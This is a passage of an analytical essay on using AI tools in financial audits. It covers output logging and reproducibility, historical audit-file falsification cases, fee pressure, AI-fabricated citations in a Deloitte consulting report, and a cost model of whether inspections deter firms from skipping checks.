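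Records are better at showing that a check was skipped than at proving that it was done properly. If a log shows that a manager approved 200 sentences in 40 seconds, the manager cannot have read them, but a log showing 40 minutes proves only that the manager had enough time to read them.

The evidence that the corrected sentence is right is the analysis of prices and volumes, which would be just as convincing if nobody had kept a record. The record adds no support, because if the accountant and the controller had both let "on strong demand" through, the false sentence would have had the same approval and an equally unbroken hash chain. The record does make the sentence quicker to test, because a checker can use it to find the two cells and the analysis.

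### When nobody can repeat the output

Auditors often verify a calculation by repeating it, but an LLM may give a different answer to the same prompt because it usually chooses words partly at random. Companies can reduce the randomness in many models, although this doesn't guarantee identical answers.

*LLM Output Drift* (2025) measures differences between runs on financial tasks in two ways. The first counts the single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other, then divides by the length of the longer answer. Going from "Revenue rose 6%" to "Revenue rose 8%" takes one change in 15 characters, a score of about 0.07. Going from "Revenue rose 6%" to "Revenue increased by 6%" takes nine changes in 23 characters, a score of about 0.39, even though the meaning is the same. The second method therefore checks whether the numbers or cited sources differ, which matters most in a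 set of accounts.

The documentation standards require that an outsider be able to understand the work, not reproduce it word for word. A firm can meet that test by saving the output. But if an inspector reruns the prompt and gets a different answer, the difference doesn't show whether someone tampered with the saved version or the model's output varied between runs. To tell, the inspector needs a digital fingerprint of the output made at the time of the original run.

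Variation also lets people choose the answer they want. Suppose a tool flags a risky contract in 70% of runs. An auditor who runs it once has a 30% chance of getting a clean result, but this rises to 66% (1 − 0.7³) if the auditor runs it up to three times and stops at the first clean result.

The FRC lets the audit team decide whether to document every run of an AI tool or only the last. ISA 230 requires auditors to explain how they dealt with information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter, but it also lets them discard superseded drafts. A team that got two unwelcome answers before a clean one could easily treat the first two as drafts. Software that saved every run automatically would take this choice away from the person who wanted the clean result.

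Even an exact version number may become useless during the retention period. American audit firms must keep the file for seven years after releasing a report, but suppliers often withdraw models within a few years, so the file may name a model that nobody can run any more. Some supplied tools change continuously and have no version numbers. For these tools, the FRC expects the firm to document how it ensures they remain suitable.

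A firm that uses a model with downloadable weights can store a copy of the model and the software needed to run it. For other models, the firm can keep its certification tests and their results for as long as it keeps the audit file. An inspector in 2033 couldn't reproduce the output of one of these models, but could see how often that version had been wrong in the tests.

### What the record leaves out

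Zhao distinguishes a log's integrity from its completeness. A hash chain can show that nobody altered the entries, but it can't reveal an event that the software never recorded. Auditors already make the same distinction when they test sales.

An auditor looking for missing sales starts from something outside the ledger, such as delivery notes. A company could check its AI log in a similar way, starting from the supplier's bill. If the supplier charged for 1,240 requests and the log contains 1,200, the company has 40 requests to explain. This works only for requests made through the company's own account, because an analyst's use of a personal chatbot appears in neither record.

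A complete log doesn't show what an answer left out. If a summary omits a contract's rejection clause, someone has to reread the contract to find the omission.

### Explanations written afterwards

ISA 230 states that documentation auditors prepare after the work is likely to be less accurate than documentation they prepare at the time. Explanations of AI output have a similar weakness, because many come from a separate calculation made after the model has produced its result.

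The FRC accepts such explanations where they suit the tool's purpose. One technique it mentions, SHAP, estimates how much each feature of a journal contributed to its score by comparing results with and without that feature, across many combinations of the other features. SHAP relates the model's inputs to its output but doesn't describe the steps in between. This is enough in the journal example, where auditors use the explanation only to decide what to investigate, but it would not be enough if they cleared a journal because the explanation sounded harmless.

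Asking an LLM why it wrote "on strong demand" is even less reliable, because the LLM generates new text that may have little to do with how it produced the original. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company could save that too. Research in 2026 finds that this reasoning often gives useful clues to how a model reached its answer, but is not a complete or dependable account. The company should therefore not treat saved reasoning as proof that the model used the right method.

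### Falsified audit files

A hash chain would expose some of the ways people have falsified conventional audit files, but not all. It would have suited the case of MaughanSullivan, a small American firm. The PCAOB (2025) found that a partner, Maughan, gave its inspectors altered and backdated documents in both 2020 and 2023. If an outsider had held a fingerprint of each finished file, inspectors could have detected any change made after the fingerprint was taken.

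Some Deloitte Canada auditors entered false dates when they signed off working papers. Until November 2016, the firm's audit software let them choose the sign-off date. An update then made the software take the date from the computer's clock, so some auditors changed the clock. According to CPAB's *Order* (2021), the practice continued until early March 2018 and affected the audits of 29 listed or otherwise publicly reporting clients.

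According to CPA Ontario's *Settlement Agreement* with the firm, staff at its national office had foreseen this way of backdating and considered telling auditors not to do it. They decided against a warning, partly because they feared it would spread the idea. The agreement records 930 instances of backdating in at least 39 audits of public and private organisations. More than half of those instances occurred after the auditor had issued the report.

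A program meant to improve the files often prompted the backdating. It searched for missing sign-offs and dates in the wrong order, such as a review dated before the work was finished. Team members then asked colleagues, including partners, to fill the gaps with earlier dates. Some auditors also deleted and replaced sign-offs to put the dates in order, according to the PCAOB order quoted by Compliance Week. An AI tool that checks files for completeness could have the same effect if staff can pass its checks by changing the record.

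The auditors told investigators that they were backdating to show when they had actually done the work, but CPA Ontario found that many of the dates they chose were wrong. Deloitte reported finding no evidence that warranted withdrawing an audit report, but CPA Ontario concluded that nobody could establish the full extent of the backdating or its effects. The computers' event logs went back six months at most, and most of the known cases came from a review of about 83,000 emails.

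Deloitte neither admitted nor denied the findings of CPAB and the PCAOB, but in the Ontario settlement it admitted breaking professional rules and agreed to pay a C$900,000 fine. It had already stopped staff from changing their clocks. A hash chain would have preserved the false dates, whereas taking the time from a server that auditors couldn't adjust would have prevented this method of backdating. Keeping the event logs as long as the audit files would have made the damage easier to measure.

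The SEC (2024) found that staff at the American audit firm BF Borgers copied working papers from a client's earlier audits and changed only the dates, so the files described work that nobody had done. It also found that the papers regularly described planning meetings that never took place and falsely stated that the partner and a second reviewer had approved the work. The firm's audits and reviews appeared in more than 1,500 SEC filings. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings.

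In some cases, the sign-offs revealed the fraud. *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers With Fraud* (Sakowitz, Butler and colleagues, 2024) reports that one staff member used several people's usernames to sign off all the working papers within seconds. An accurate log of times and devices would make this easy to spot, if someone checked it.

Comparing the text with the dates removed would have found the copied papers, but comparing fingerprints would have missed them because a new date gives the whole file a new fingerprint. A firm that tried the same fraud today could defeat both checks by having an LLM write different minutes for every imaginary meeting. An inspector would need evidence from outside the firm's control, such as the video-call provider's list of meetings, to show that the people named in the minutes never met.

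## Competitive pressure to check less

BF Borgers could copy old working papers partly because the investors who relied on its audits never saw the files. A careless firm's audit report uses almost the same words as a careful firm's, so the two look equally good until a company collapses or corrects its accounts. Even then, the auditor may have been careful but unlucky, since reasonable assurance leaves some chance of missing a material misstatement.

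The company pays for the audit, but much of the benefit goes to investors and lenders. At American listed companies the audit committee hires the auditor, so managers can't formally pick a lenient one. But the committee sees the fee, the firm's reputation and whether the audit finished on time, and doesn't normally read the audit file. Investors see even less. In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted rules that would have made audit firms publish, among other things, how much of the work partners and managers did. It withdrew them in February 2025, before the SEC had approved them. So a firm that spends another 100 hours checking bears the cost and gets little credit.

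### Finding an error and reporting it

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng) lists this as one of the two most cited definitions. If an auditor has an 80% chance of finding a problem and a 90% chance of reporting a problem it has found, quality is 72%.

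Suppose auditors have an 80% chance of finding a problem and a 90% chance of reporting one they find. Audit quality, measured as the chance that a problem is both found and reported, is then 72%. Pressure on fees mostly threatens the chance of finding problems, because the easiest way to cut costs is to look less, while fear of losing the client threatens the chance of reporting them. AI tools could raise the chance of finding a problem to 90%, but if auditors who feared losing the client then reported only 80% of what they found, quality would still be 72%.

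In another 1981 paper, DeAngelo explained why auditors may charge less than an audit costs them in the first year, a practice called low balling. Simunic and Stein (1986) set out the argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. A new auditor has to learn the client's business, so the first audit costs the most. Suppose it costs £1.3 million, and each of the next four costs £1 million. A firm that charges a flat £1.06 million a year loses £240,000 in the first year and recovers £60,000 in each later year. If the client leaves after the second audit, the firm has lost £180,000, so a threat to leave gives the client some power in a dispute about the accounts.

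The same future income gives the firm a reason to be honest. A firm with 100 such clients could have as much as £24 million still to recover, compared with at most £480,000 for a firm with two. A scandal could drive many of the larger firm's clients away. DeAngelo treated this income as a "collateral bond" against cheating, and concluded that larger audit firms would be more independent.

Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had yet shown that auditing has a significant learning curve. They also found the connection between the size of the bond and the chance of *discovering* a problem very vague. The second objection matters more for AI, because fear of a scandal deters careless checking less than it deters concealment. A partner who hides a known error takes a deliberate risk and may leave evidence, while one who lets the team skim AI summaries hides nothing and may never learn what the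 team missed.

### Do higher fees buy better audits?

Moon (2018), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For*, found that auditors who generally charge more provide more assurance on average, but that extra fees on a particular audit don't reflect work that raises its quality. If so, a single company can often negotiate a lower fee without getting a worse audit, but it is more worrying when an audit firm lowers its fees for all its clients.

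A company that negotiates a lower audit fee may not know whether the old fee was too high or the auditor plans to do less work. FERF's *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving*, a survey by an American research foundation for finance executives, mentions a respondent who invited competing bids, kept the same auditor and reported a fee cut of 25% to 30%. The auditor's hours would help show which explanation applies, but American companies have to disclose what they pay their auditors, not how long the auditors worked.

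### When review becomes most of the cost

Suppose an auditor used to spend three hours analysing a lease, and a manager spent an hour reviewing the analysis. An AI tool cuts the three hours to five minutes, but the review still takes an hour. The total time falls from 240 minutes to 65, and review's share of it rises from 25% to 92%.

A client who asks for half off can have it without any harm to the review. If the client asks for 80% off, only 48 minutes remain, and the manager has to finish in 43. Almost any further saving has to come out of the review as well. (This ignores the cost of the tool and the manager's higher pay, both of which make a large discount harder to give.)

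Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a general theory around this imbalance. They argue that AI makes work cheap to produce as computing power and stored knowledge grow, while human checking stays scarce. Their formula for the cost of checking is roughly:

cost to verify = expert's pay × time until the truth is known ÷ expert's experience

A goodwill forecast costs more to verify than a bank reconciliation, because an auditor can check the reconciliation against the bank statement at once, while nobody knows for years whether the forecast was right. An experienced valuer can spot a bad forecast sooner, but if a valuer with twice the experience takes half the time and charges 2.5 times the hourly rate, verification costs 25% more.

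In the theory, a firm verifies a result only if verification costs less than the firm is willing to pay. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and Catalini and colleagues call these the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms use AI for these tasks anyway because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm. In an audit, the firm would save hours of work, and investors would lose money if the goodwill was worthless.

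The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The theory assumes that verification requires human time, and that people become good at it by first doing the routine work that AI is taking over. It also counts a check as ordinary production once software can measure the result. If software learned to check lease summaries reliably, the theory would no longer count that task as verification, so the claim that verification stays scarce is true partly by definition.

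Catalini and colleagues also assume that unverified AI work adds nothing useful and accumulates as waste and risk. That is too harsh for bookkeeping, where an unchecked entry may well be right. They expect AI checkers to share the blind spots of the systems they check. The accounting tests only partly support this, since different models often fail on different tasks. The theory also has not been fitted to data from audit firms. Their point about incentives applies best here. A firm decides how much to spend on a check based on its own losses, which are usually smaller than the losses of everyone who relies on the accounts.

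### KPMG asks for a discount

In 2025 KPMG International, which coordinates KPMG's national firms, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on the savings from AI. *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, cites people familiar with the talks who said KPMG International threatened to find another auditor if it didn't get a significant fee cut. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for the 2025 audit.

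AI may not explain all of that drop. KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton knew the business well enough to work faster. The second argument is odd coming from an audit firm, because in DeAngelo's account an auditor recovers its first-year loss through the savings from knowing a client. The article doesn't show that Grant Thornton checked less. Grant Thornton declined to discuss the negotiations but said that its fees reflect the cost of its people and technology. KPMG said that AI can create efficiencies but also costs money to develop and run, and that it will probably affect audits most by improving their quality.

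The case matters mostly as a precedent, because if one of the world's largest auditors argues that AI should make an audit cheaper, its clients can make the same argument. FERF reports that some finance executives are already asking where the savings go. Consulting clients are also pressing the Big Four and Accenture for savings, according to The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026).

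Audit fees haven't fallen overall so far. Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026) puts total audit fees at companies that file with the SEC at a record $18.7 billion for the 2025 financial year. Average total fees per company rose 7%, from $3.14 million to $3.36 million. Some of that increase may come from a change in which companies are counted, because the number reporting fees fell to 6,674, the lowest in 20 years, and those that drop out are often small. In Europe, average audit fees rose in all but one of the countries in the survey The Irish Times cites.

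Audit firms can face pressure to check less even when fees are rising, because wages and AI systems also cost more than they used to. A firm can charge more while its managers spend less time on each review. But the evidence that AI has already started a price war in auditing is a single fee cut of $59,000, while total fees are at a record high.

### The Deloitte Australia report

The best-known case of a large accounting firm selling faulty AI-assisted work was a consulting project, not an audit of financial statements. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients.

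The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited three academic works that didn't exist and attributed words to a Federal Court judgment that weren't in it (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media (Fortune, 2025). A journalist then passed a welfare academic's concerns to DEWR, which emailed Deloitte asking for an answer by the end of the day.

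The department quietly uploaded a corrected version on the Friday before a long weekend, with the reference list rewritten and more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes removed. Deloitte admitted using AI and refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value, according to CFO Dive. The department said the substance of the review had not changed. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

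So Deloitte had a review process, and its staff skipped it. No public evidence shows that the price of the contract was the reason, and carelessness explains the failure at least as well. Looking up the missing papers would have taken minutes, so the case also doesn't fit the theory that firms skip checks because they are expensive.

In similar cases, outsiders also found the errors. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The opposing lawyers had looked for the decisions and couldn't find them. In November 2025 a Canadian news site, The Independent, found false citations in a health workforce plan for which Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. Deloitte's Canadian firm said it had used AI for a small number of the citations but not to write the report.

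In all of these cases an outsider could read the document and look up its sources, but audit files are confidential. If an AI tool invented a clause in a contract summary and nobody on the audit team checked it, no outside reader could catch the mistake. The absence of similar scandals in auditing is therefore weak evidence that auditors check more carefully than consultants.

### Private equity owners

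Private equity funds buy businesses with investors' money and usually aim to sell them within several years. Since 2021 they have bought large stakes in accounting firms, including EisnerAmper and Grant Thornton in the United States. Cinven, a European fund manager, has invested in Grant Thornton UK, which audits KPMG International. A reader commenting on Going Concern's *KPMG Brings AI Talking Points to a Fee Negotiation* notes that Grant Thornton UK's audit practice has stayed formally independent.

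American deals use a similar split because state laws require licensed accountants to control an audit practice. The investors own the tax and consulting business, which typically supplies the audit practice with staff, offices and technology. The investors don't sign audit opinions, but they can influence how many staff and which tools the auditors have.

The worry follows from DeAngelo's theory. Future income deters a firm from cutting corners only if its owners expect to collect it. An error in a 2026 goodwill figure might not surface until 2030, after the fund has sold. In principle the next buyer would pay less for a firm that had been cutting corners, but buyers can't easily judge the quality of old audits either.

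Traditional partnerships have a similar problem. A partner who retires in three years has little reason to give up profit now for a testing system that takes ten years to pay off. Outside investors may be more willing to fund one, so it isn't obvious which kind of owner would check more.

There is little direct evidence. Christensen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *The Audit Quality Effects of Small Audit Firm Mergers*, found that audit quality fell after small American firms merged between 2004 and 2016. This is relevant because private equity funds often expand the audit firms they own by buying smaller ones, but these mergers took place before private equity became a major investor in the industry. One of the study's two measures of quality was audit fees, which can't show whether cheaper audits are worse. The other, deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors found, is more informative.

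### Insights as a sales pitch

The executives in FERF's survey wanted more insight from their auditors, within the limits of the independence rules. Clients can't see how carefully an auditor checked a lease, so a firm under pressure to justify its fee could sensibly move effort from such checks to AI-generated analysis that impresses the finance director.

On 16 November 2026 the FRC published guidance on the risk that auditors lose their independence by sharing AI-derived insights. It covers telling a company about the insights and giving the company access to the auditor's technology. The guidance adds no new requirements, according to *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026). *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) explains that the FRC wrote it after auditors asked for help applying the existing ethical standard.

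The FRC describes four threats. In the case of the hypothetical manufacturer, they might look like this:

| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
| Management | The auditor's tool ranks customers by profit, and the auditor in effect decides which ones to drop |
| Self-review | The tool estimates bad debts, management puts the number in the accounts, and the auditor then audits it |
| Self-interest | The auditor demonstrates a forecasting tool in the hope of selling it later |
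| Familiarity | The auditor gives the finance director so much business advice that outsiders see them as colleagues |

The risk is greater when the work behind an insight isn't part of the audit. If the auditor's software finds that the manufacturer paid 30 invoices twice, that is a normal result of testing the accounts, and the auditor should report any significant weakness in the controls. Advice on the pump division's pricing, however, falls outside the audit. The FRC also warns that if the technology is new or the company lacks it, an outsider may think the auditor is showing it off as a "basis for winning future work". Hodge (2026), in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*, reads this as a warning against overhyping AI to sell more services.

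Under the guidance, auditors don't have to formally document their thinking about every insight, and telling the board something that an auditing standard requires them to report doesn't threaten their independence. That seems reasonable, since a stricter rule might discourage auditors from mentioning a real control problem. But the guidance is about independence, so a firm could follow it and still spend too much of the audit's budget on charts.

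### The case that competition will improve audits

Optimists argue that AI may lead auditors to test more, because people often buy more of something when it gets cheaper. If testing a contract by hand costs £50, a budget of £10,000 covers 200 contracts. If an AI tool and a quick human check cut the cost to £5, the same budget covers 2,000, and a firm could lower its fee by a third and still test far more than before. Cohn (2026), in *EY leverages AI for audit*, reports that EY is using AI to make its audits more thorough. EY has an obvious interest in the claim, but it has also spent heavily on the technology, and the optimists' argument doesn't depend on its good intentions.

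Reputation also gives audit firms a reason to check AI output. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, argues that future fee income lets firms enforce quality on themselves, especially when it comes from many clients, and that regulation should support these private incentives. Companies also pay for credibility. Simunic and Stein note that when a company first sells securities to the public, it often replaces a satisfactory local auditor with a famous one. A firm that became known for unchecked AI output would lose this business. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest firms, lost nearly all its clients within months in 2002 over its work for Enron.

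Compliance Week describes research in which small American audit firms generally lost their public clients or left the market after a bad inspection report. Large firms are harder to punish this way. The Big Four collect 69% of American audit fees, according to Ideagen, and a multinational that leaves one of them may find that another can't take the job because it already does the company's consulting.

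Liability also deters firms from cutting back on checks, although not as much as one might think. The SEC charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misreporting (17%), and charged the largest firms less often, according to Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018). Auditors should be charged in well under 100% of cases, since managers can deceive a careful auditor, and the largest firms may be charged less often because they do better audits. *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC and the PCAOB together brought 39 actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Investors can also sue, and a settlement may cost a firm far more than any regulator's fine.

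The optimists' strongest evidence is the track record of audits. Clients have chosen and paid their auditors for more than a century, and if this ruined audits, published accounts should be full of errors. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (*The State of Audit Quality*, 2025) found that serious restatements at American public companies have been relatively rare since 2007, at least compared with a 5% audit risk, and seem to be getting rarer. Of the 20 audit committee members they interviewed, 19 called audit quality in the market strong.

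By one estimate, the market value lost around material restatements is about 0.025% of the market's average annual value. In a market worth $60 trillion, that would be $15 billion, which is tiny compared with the market but not far below what companies spend on audits.

But restatements leave out errors that nobody found, and audit committee members aren't neutral judges because they hire the auditors. Inspection results are less encouraging. Ho (2026), in *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey*, reports that the share of inspected audits worldwide with at least one finding fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose to 35% in 2025. A finding usually means that the auditor did too little work or recorded too little of it, and the accounts may still be right. The rise began before auditors widely used generative AI, so AI probably didn't cause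 much of it.

The record shows that audits can be decent despite commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence about audits that use AI, because until recently an auditor who wanted to skip the work had to leave the documentation blank or fabricate it. A language model can now write a plausible analysis in seconds, and the audit team can file it in good faith.

### What would settle it

Fees can't settle the argument, because both sides expect AI to make some audits cheaper. They disagree about what happens inside the audit:

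| Measurement | If pressure reduces checking | If AI improves audits |
|---|---|---|
| Time people spend reviewing each material AI output | Falls most where clients win large discounts | Falls on simple items, holds steady or rises on difficult ones |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Falls as the number of outputs per reviewer rises | Stays the same or rises |
| Errors that auditors find and get corrected before publication | Fall, although the accounts are no cleaner | Rise at first, then fall as companies improve |
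| Misstatements that come to light years later | Rise | Fall |

The third measurement is the hardest to interpret, because auditors would also find fewer errors if companies made fewer. Researchers could address this by having a separate team repeat a small random sample of audits in full. That would be expensive, but a few dozen repeat audits might be enough to detect a large difference.

British law also offers a natural experiment. Listed companies must put their audit out to tender at least every ten years, so the deadline creates price pressure at a time that has little to do with the state of the accounts. If pressure reduces checking, human review hours should fall after these tenders by more than the use of AI would explain, and reviewers should catch fewer planted errors than on audits that weren't due for tender. If the optimists are right, the audits should get cheaper and reviewers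 should catch just as many errors.

Audit firms have the timesheets and software logs needed to measure how their tools affect audit quality, though none of the six firms in the FRC's 2025 review was formally doing so. A firm confident in its audits could start measuring this and publish the results, which would also give clients a reason other than price to choose it.

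## Whether records and inspections offset competitive pressure

An audit firm under pressure to cut its fee may still do a check if it would lose more by skipping it. Good records of AI output can make skipping a check riskier, but only if an inspector is likely to read them and the firm stands to lose a lot when the inspector finds a gap.

### When skipping a check pays

The following model is illustrative and uses made-up numbers. An audit firm can pay a valuation specialist £40,000 to rework a goodwill forecast that an AI tool has already reviewed, or it can skip this check. If the firm cares only about money, it skips the check when:

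c > q × d × L

Here c is the cost of the check, q is the chance that a regulator inspects that part of the audit, and d is the chance that the inspector then notices the omission. L is what the firm then loses through fines, extra work and lost clients. Suppose L is £2 million and q is 5%.

If the firm keeps poor records, an inspector may struggle to tell whether a person or the tool did the work, and the chance of detecting a skipped check, d, might be only 20%. The expected loss from skipping is then 5% × 20% × £2 million, or £20,000, which is less than the cost of the check, so the firm skips it. Good provenance records and audit trails might raise d to 80%. The expected loss is then £80,000, which is more than the cost of the check, so the firm does it.

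The firm could also skip the check and spend £5,000 on a false record of it. Suppose this lowers d to 30%.

| What the firm does | Expected cost if q is 5% | Expected cost if q is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Does the check | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Skips it, with poor records | £20,000 | £4,000 |
| Skips it, with good records | £80,000 | £16,000 |
| Skips it and fakes the record | £35,000 | £11,000 |

Leaving forgery aside, a firm with good records does the check as long as the inspection rate, q, is above 2.5%. With poor records, q would have to be above 10%. Good records can therefore make up for a lot of missing inspections, but at an inspection rate of 1% even a firm with good records skips the check.

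In both columns, faking the record is cheaper than doing the check. When q is 5%, the difference is only £5,000. If inspectors compared the record with the specialist's timesheets and caught 40% of fakes instead of 30%, faking would cost £45,000, more than the check. But an LLM can write a convincing valuation memo for almost nothing, so the £5,000 assumed for producing a fake may be too high.

Regulators can also punish forgery more heavily than a skipped check. In 2022 a British tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million because its staff had misled FRC inspectors, partly with false meeting minutes. If L were that large for forgery, faking one record would cost £221,000 on average at a 5% inspection rate.

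### What the model leaves out

Most auditors care about more than money, and many would refuse to forge a record at any price. The model also assumes that the firm knows q and d, but the firm can only guess their values. A cautious firm may check more than the formula suggests because it fears a rare disaster more than it values a steady saving.

The check can also benefit the firm without an inspection, because it might find an error before investors do. If it has a 1% chance of preventing a £3 million lawsuit, skipping it costs the firm another £30,000 on average. That is enough to make the check worthwhile at an inspection rate of 5%, even with poor records.

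A partner's incentives can also differ from the firm's. A partner whose bonus depends on the profit from one audit gains from skipping the check, while all the partners share any fine. But a ban can end that partner's career, so the partner may face a greater risk than the firm does.

For AI, the biggest omission is firms' use of the same tool on many audits. Suppose a firm trusts the tool enough to drop the £40,000 check from 200 audits, saving £8 million. If q is 5% and d is 80%, inspectors will look at about ten of those audits and almost certainly notice the missing check in at least one. But if the regulator treats all the missing checks as a single fault and the firm loses £2 million in total, the firm is still £6 million better off. Inspections are good at finding a firm-wide shortcut, but they deter it only if the penalty grows with the number of audits affected.

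### What inspections have done to audits

Studies of real inspections suggest that auditors respond to them. The PCAOB inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but for years some countries, including China, kept its inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared clients of foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with clients of those it couldn't.

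The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more material weaknesses. Their clients also showed fewer signs of earnings management (bending accounting judgments to reach a profit target). The two groups hadn't differed in these ways before inspections began, so those open to inspection probably hadn't just been better all along. Still, countries that admitted the inspectors may have tightened their own supervision around the same time. In the model's terms, Lamoreaux compared a q above zero with a q of zero, so the study can't be used to estimate how much changes when q falls from 5% to 1%.

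*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) compared how audit firms changed over time, depending on how often inspectors found fault with their audits of internal control. Firms that drew more criticism later issued more adverse opinions on their clients' controls, and their fees rose.

The increase in adverse opinions included clients whose accounts contained misstatements at the time, which suggests that many of these opinions were justified and not issued merely to protect the auditor from the next inspector. The higher fees are also consistent with the firms doing more work. This is fairly good evidence that inspectors can restore checks that a firm has neglected, provided they look for the right ones.

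Investors seem to value inspections too. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compares companies whose auditors became subject to inspection at different times. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, as one would expect if investors trusted the numbers more.

An inspection can help a careful firm compete. *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2017) found that foreign auditors gained 4% to 6% in market share after the PCAOB published reports on them, relative to auditors it hadn't inspected. But in the United States, *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that inspection reports had little effect on which auditors clients chose. One possible reason is that every American auditor of listed companies faces inspection, so inspection doesn't distinguish a firm from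 its rivals. The reports also leave out most criticism of a firm's quality system unless the firm fails to fix it.

All of this research covers audits from before firms used LLMs, and it measures audit quality indirectly. It supports the view that inspections make auditors work harder, but it can't show whether inspectors would notice that nobody had checked an AI summary.

### When the paperwork replaces the check

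Inspectors mostly judge an audit by its file, so a firm can improve its inspection results by improving the file. Australian audit partners interviewed for *Public Oversight of Audit Firms* (Dowling, Knechel and Moroney, 2018) said that the regulator had become more coercive and firms more focused on compliance. Partners have a reason to complain about their regulator, so these interviews are weaker evidence than the studies of opinions and fees. The backdating at Deloitte Canada is harder to dismiss, because a program meant to make files more complete led staff to falsify them.

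AI could make this problem worse. Suppose a firm has 20 hours to review 200 AI lease summaries and requires a written note on each to satisfy inspectors. If each note takes three minutes, the notes take 10 of the 20 hours. A reviewer short of time could also have an LLM write the notes, and the file would look excellent even if nobody had opened the leases.

CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board’s credibility problem* reports a call for inspectors to better distinguish real errors from "paperwork issues". The distinction makes sense for a missing date on a lease the auditor clearly read. But if an auditor relied on an AI output and saved neither the prompt nor the answer, the missing record may be the only sign that nobody did the work.

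### How likely an inspection is now

American law requires the PCAOB to inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and the rest at least every three years. According to *AI and the Pursuit of Audit Quality*, a 2025 speech by a PCAOB board member, inspectors reviewed 255 audits by the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in 2024, or about 64 per firm.

If a firm audits 1,000 listed companies and 64 of those audits are inspected, each audit has an average 6.4% chance of inspection. Inspectors look at only parts of each audit, so if they examine half of the important areas, the chance that they review any one check is 3.2%. That is only a little above the 2.5% at which checking is worthwhile with good records. The chance varies widely between audits, because inspectors choose many for their risk and some at random. A partner auditing a troubled bank should expect inspection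 far more than one auditing a stable water company.

The speech also criticises how the PCAOB allocates its inspections. The Big Four audit about 80% of the American stock market by value, while other American firms together audit less than 2%. Yet in 2024 inspectors reviewed 179 audits by the next ten large firms and visited 74 smaller American firms. Inspecting the largest firms more would protect more money, but the law requires the visits to small firms, and BF Borgers showed how bad a smaller firm's audits can be.

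Recent inspection results look remarkably good. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, analyses them in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). In 2022 and 2023, inspectors found that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion in 26% of the Big Four audits they reviewed. The share fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At EY it fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025.

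Kramer calculates odds of about 1 in 14,000 that chance alone explains the Big Four's drop from 2024 to 2025. Audits may have improved, or inspectors may have become more lenient, and it's impossible to tell which from the rate alone. Suppose 30% of audits were seriously deficient and inspectors caught two-thirds of them, for a rate of 20%. The rate would fall to 8% if the share of deficient audits dropped to 12%, or if that share stayed the same but inspectors caught only 27% of them. A change in which audits the PCAOB selects could have a similar effect.

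Kramer suspects leniency, partly because the trend of earlier years would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. Firms can also contest a draft report with the board, then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. The board dated the four reports between 21 May and 22 July 2026, whereas the previous year's four all had the same date. Kramer thinks some firms may have had findings removed in the meantime, but concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process. The dates are weak evidence, and the unexplained size of the drop is a better reason for doubt. Audit committees can ask their auditors what the draft reports contained, and the PCAOB allows auditors to answer.

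### How much a firm can lose

Most fines are far below the model's £2 million. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* shows that the median fine for a firm in an auditing case was $75,000 while Erica Williams chaired the PCAOB, from January 2022 to July 2025. The median since 2002 is $20,000. If L were only £75,000 and d were 80%, the PCAOB would have to inspect two-thirds of all audits to make a £40,000 check worthwhile. Any deterrent to a large firm skipping checks must therefore come mostly from lost clients, lawsuits and the occasional very large fine.

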